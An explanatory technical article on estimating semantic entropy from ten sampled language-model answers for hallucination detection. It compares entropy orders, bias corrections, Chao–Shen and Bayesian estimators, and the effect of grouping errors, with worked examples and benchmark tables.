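With so few answers, the order of the entropy often makes no difference. If an operator counts five answers per question, they can split into groups in only seven ways: 5, 4–1, 3–2, 3–1–1, 2–2–1, 2–1–1–1 and 1–1–1–1–1. Each split is more even than the one before it, so Shannon entropy and every Rényi or Tsallis entropy of positive order rank the splits the same way. Changing the order therefore doesn't change the AUROC, and the same is true with fewer than five answers.

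Ten answers can split in 42 ways, which makes 861 pairs of splits. Shannon entropy and entropy of order 2 rank only 28 of these pairs in opposite ways, about 3%. Order 2 also produces some ties that Shannon entropy does not. One of the 28 pairs is 5–5 and 7–1–1–1. Shannon entropy rates 7–1–1–1 as more uncertain (0.940 against 0.693), while Tsallis entropy of order 2 rates 5–5 as slightly more uncertain (0.50 against 0.48). The effect on a benchmark depends on how common such splits are. The order has more influence when entropy is computed from the eigenvalues of a similarity matrix, because the eigenvalues can take many more values.

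### Estimating an entropy from ten answers

A small sample usually makes a model look more certain than it is. Some possible answers do not appear in the sample, and because entropy is concave, random variation in the answers' shares lowers the entropy estimate on average. In an example from McCabe and colleagues, the answers to a question have five possible meanings, with probabilities in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. The least likely meaning appears less than once, on average, in a sample of ten answers.

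The Miller–Madow correction is a standard way to reduce this bias in Shannon entropy. It adds (groups seen − 1) / (2 × number of answers) to the estimate. For the 6–3–1 split in the Canada example, it adds 2/20, which raises the entropy from 0.898 to 0.998.

The correction can change how splits rank by uncertainty. A 6–4 split has a raw Shannon entropy of 0.673, and an 8–1–1 split has 0.639. After the correction, the values are 0.723 and 0.739, so the 8–1–1 split ranks as more uncertain.

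Tsallis entropy of order 2 is easier to estimate because it is the probability that two independent answers differ in meaning. Ten answers form 45 pairs. In the 6–3–1 split, 6 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 27 pairs differ, which gives an estimate of 27/45 = 0.60. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true value. The raw formula gives 1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1² = 0.54 because it also pairs each answer with itself, and those pairs never differ.

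No score calculated from ten sampled answers can equal Shannon entropy on average for every distribution. The average value of any such score is a polynomial of degree at most ten in the groups' probabilities, and Shannon entropy is not a polynomial because its terms have the form −p ln p. The probability that two answers differ is a polynomial of degree two, so it can be estimated without bias.

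Rényi entropy of order 2 is minus the logarithm of the probability that two answers agree. Taking the logarithm of an unbiased estimate of this probability reintroduces bias, because the logarithm is curved and overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel out. For two equally likely meanings and samples of ten answers, the unbiased estimate averages 0.5, but its negative logarithm averages 0.702, above the correct 0.693.

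The problem is much worse when answers rarely agree. With 100 equally likely meanings, there is a 63% chance that all ten answers differ. If they do, the estimated probability of agreement is zero, so the Rényi estimate is infinite. The Tsallis estimate is 1, close to the true value of 0.99. The raw Shannon estimate is ln 10 = 2.303, half the true value of 4.605.

These corrections matter less for flagging answers. For a fixed sample of ten answers, the unbiased Tsallis estimate is 10/9 of the raw value, so both rank the questions in the same order. Taking the logarithm does not change the ranking either. The Tsallis correction is useful when the number of answers varies between questions or when an operator wants to report the probability of disagreement.

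### Counting unseen meanings

McCabe and colleagues borrow a stronger correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The method uses the number of groups that contain only one answer. In the 6–3–1 split, one answer in ten is alone in its group, so the sample covers an estimated 90% of the model's probability. The estimated number of meanings is 3 / 0.9 = 3.33.

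The Chao–Shen estimate corrects the entropy by multiplying each group's share by the same figure, 0.9, and then giving more weight to groups that a sample of ten could easily have missed. For the 6–3–1 split, this raises the Shannon entropy to 1.057.

The species method fails when every answer is in its own group, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues therefore add a second count based on how similar the answers are. They use the larger of the two counts, or only the second when the species method fails.

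They tested five models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters on four question sets. They treated the semantic entropy of 100 answers as the true value and measured the error in estimates from ten answers. The table gives the mean squared error for two of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

| Estimate from ten answers | Gemma-3-12B, BioASQ | Mistral-7B, SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw Shannon entropy | 1.79 | 1.37 |
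| Chao–Shen | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| Combined method | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The combined method had the smallest error in all 20 combinations. However, it can overcorrect when a very rare answer appears among the first ten, because its estimate then allows for many similar unseen answers.

Better estimates were not always better at detecting errors. McCabe and colleagues ranked 11 scores by AUROC and calculated a 95% range for each rank. The table lists nine of the scores.

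| Score | How it compares answers | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel language entropy | degrees of similarity | 1–3 |
| Similarity-based count of meanings | degrees of similarity | 1–3 |
| Combined count of meanings | both | 1–4 |
| Shannon entropy corrected with the combined count | both | 4–5 |
| Raw count of meanings | hard groups | 7–11 |
| Species-based count of meanings | hard groups | 7–11 |
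| Raw Shannon entropy | hard groups | 7–11 |
| Chao–Shen | hard groups | 7–11 |
| Shannon entropy with answer probabilities | hard groups | 7–11 |

The Chao–Shen correction reduced the estimation error in every combination, but it has the same range of ranks as the raw entropy. The raw count of meanings, which is equivalent to an entropy of order 0, also has the same range of ranks as Shannon entropy. All the scores in the top four rows use degrees of similarity.

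Contrary to this pattern, an entropy over whole answers that ignores meaning ranked third or fourth, above every score that relied only on hard groups. However, in Nikitin and colleagues' tests of their two largest models, a similar entropy did worse than semantic entropy on all five question sets.

### Bayesian estimates

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, combine three kinds of information to learn more from each answer. They start with a belief about how many meanings a question is likely to have, based on 200 other questions from the same set, and update it using the number of answers in each group. They then rule out any distribution that gives a group less probability than the total for its distinct sampled answers. The score is the average Shannon entropy over the remaining distributions.

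The last step makes even one answer informative. If the model gave a single sampled answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together have a probability of at most 0.05, so the entropy is probably low. Estimating entropy from counts alone always gives zero when there is only one answer, whatever its probability.

Ciosek and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four question sets. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the 12 combinations.

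| Answers per question | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.749 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.016 |

Both scores estimate Shannon entropy, so the gain comes from using the available information better. Changing the order could not have improved the discrete score here, because all positive orders rank splits of two or five answers identically.

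The method can also stop sampling once its estimate is precise enough, so easy questions need fewer answers than hard ones. On average, it needed 59% as many answers as ordinary semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. But it requires the probabilities of the sampled answers.

### The effect of grouping errors

All these corrections assume that the answers are grouped correctly. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic grouping with a person's grouping of answers from GPT-4o-mini. The inference model they used matched the person's judgments on 85% of pairs for questions whose answers had several meanings, and on 89% for questions whose answers all meant the same thing. In the latter case, it wrongly separated about one pair in nine.

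A single mistake in grouping answers by meaning can affect the measured uncertainty more than the choice of formula does. If ten answers truly split 9–1, but the software fails to recognize that three of the nine are paraphrases of the other six, it records a 6–3–1 split.

| Entropy | Correct groups (9–1) | One group wrongly divided (6–3–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon, raw | 0.325 | 0.898 |
| Shannon, Miller–Madow | 0.375 | 0.998 |
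| Tsallis, q = 2, raw | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Tsallis, q = 2, unbiased | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The mistake multiplies every value by about three and works in the opposite direction to the small-sample bias, so correcting only the bias can move an estimate further from the truth. With longer answers, the software may put all ten in separate groups because each includes a slightly different detail. Every such question then gets the same maximum score, whichever entropy the operator uses.
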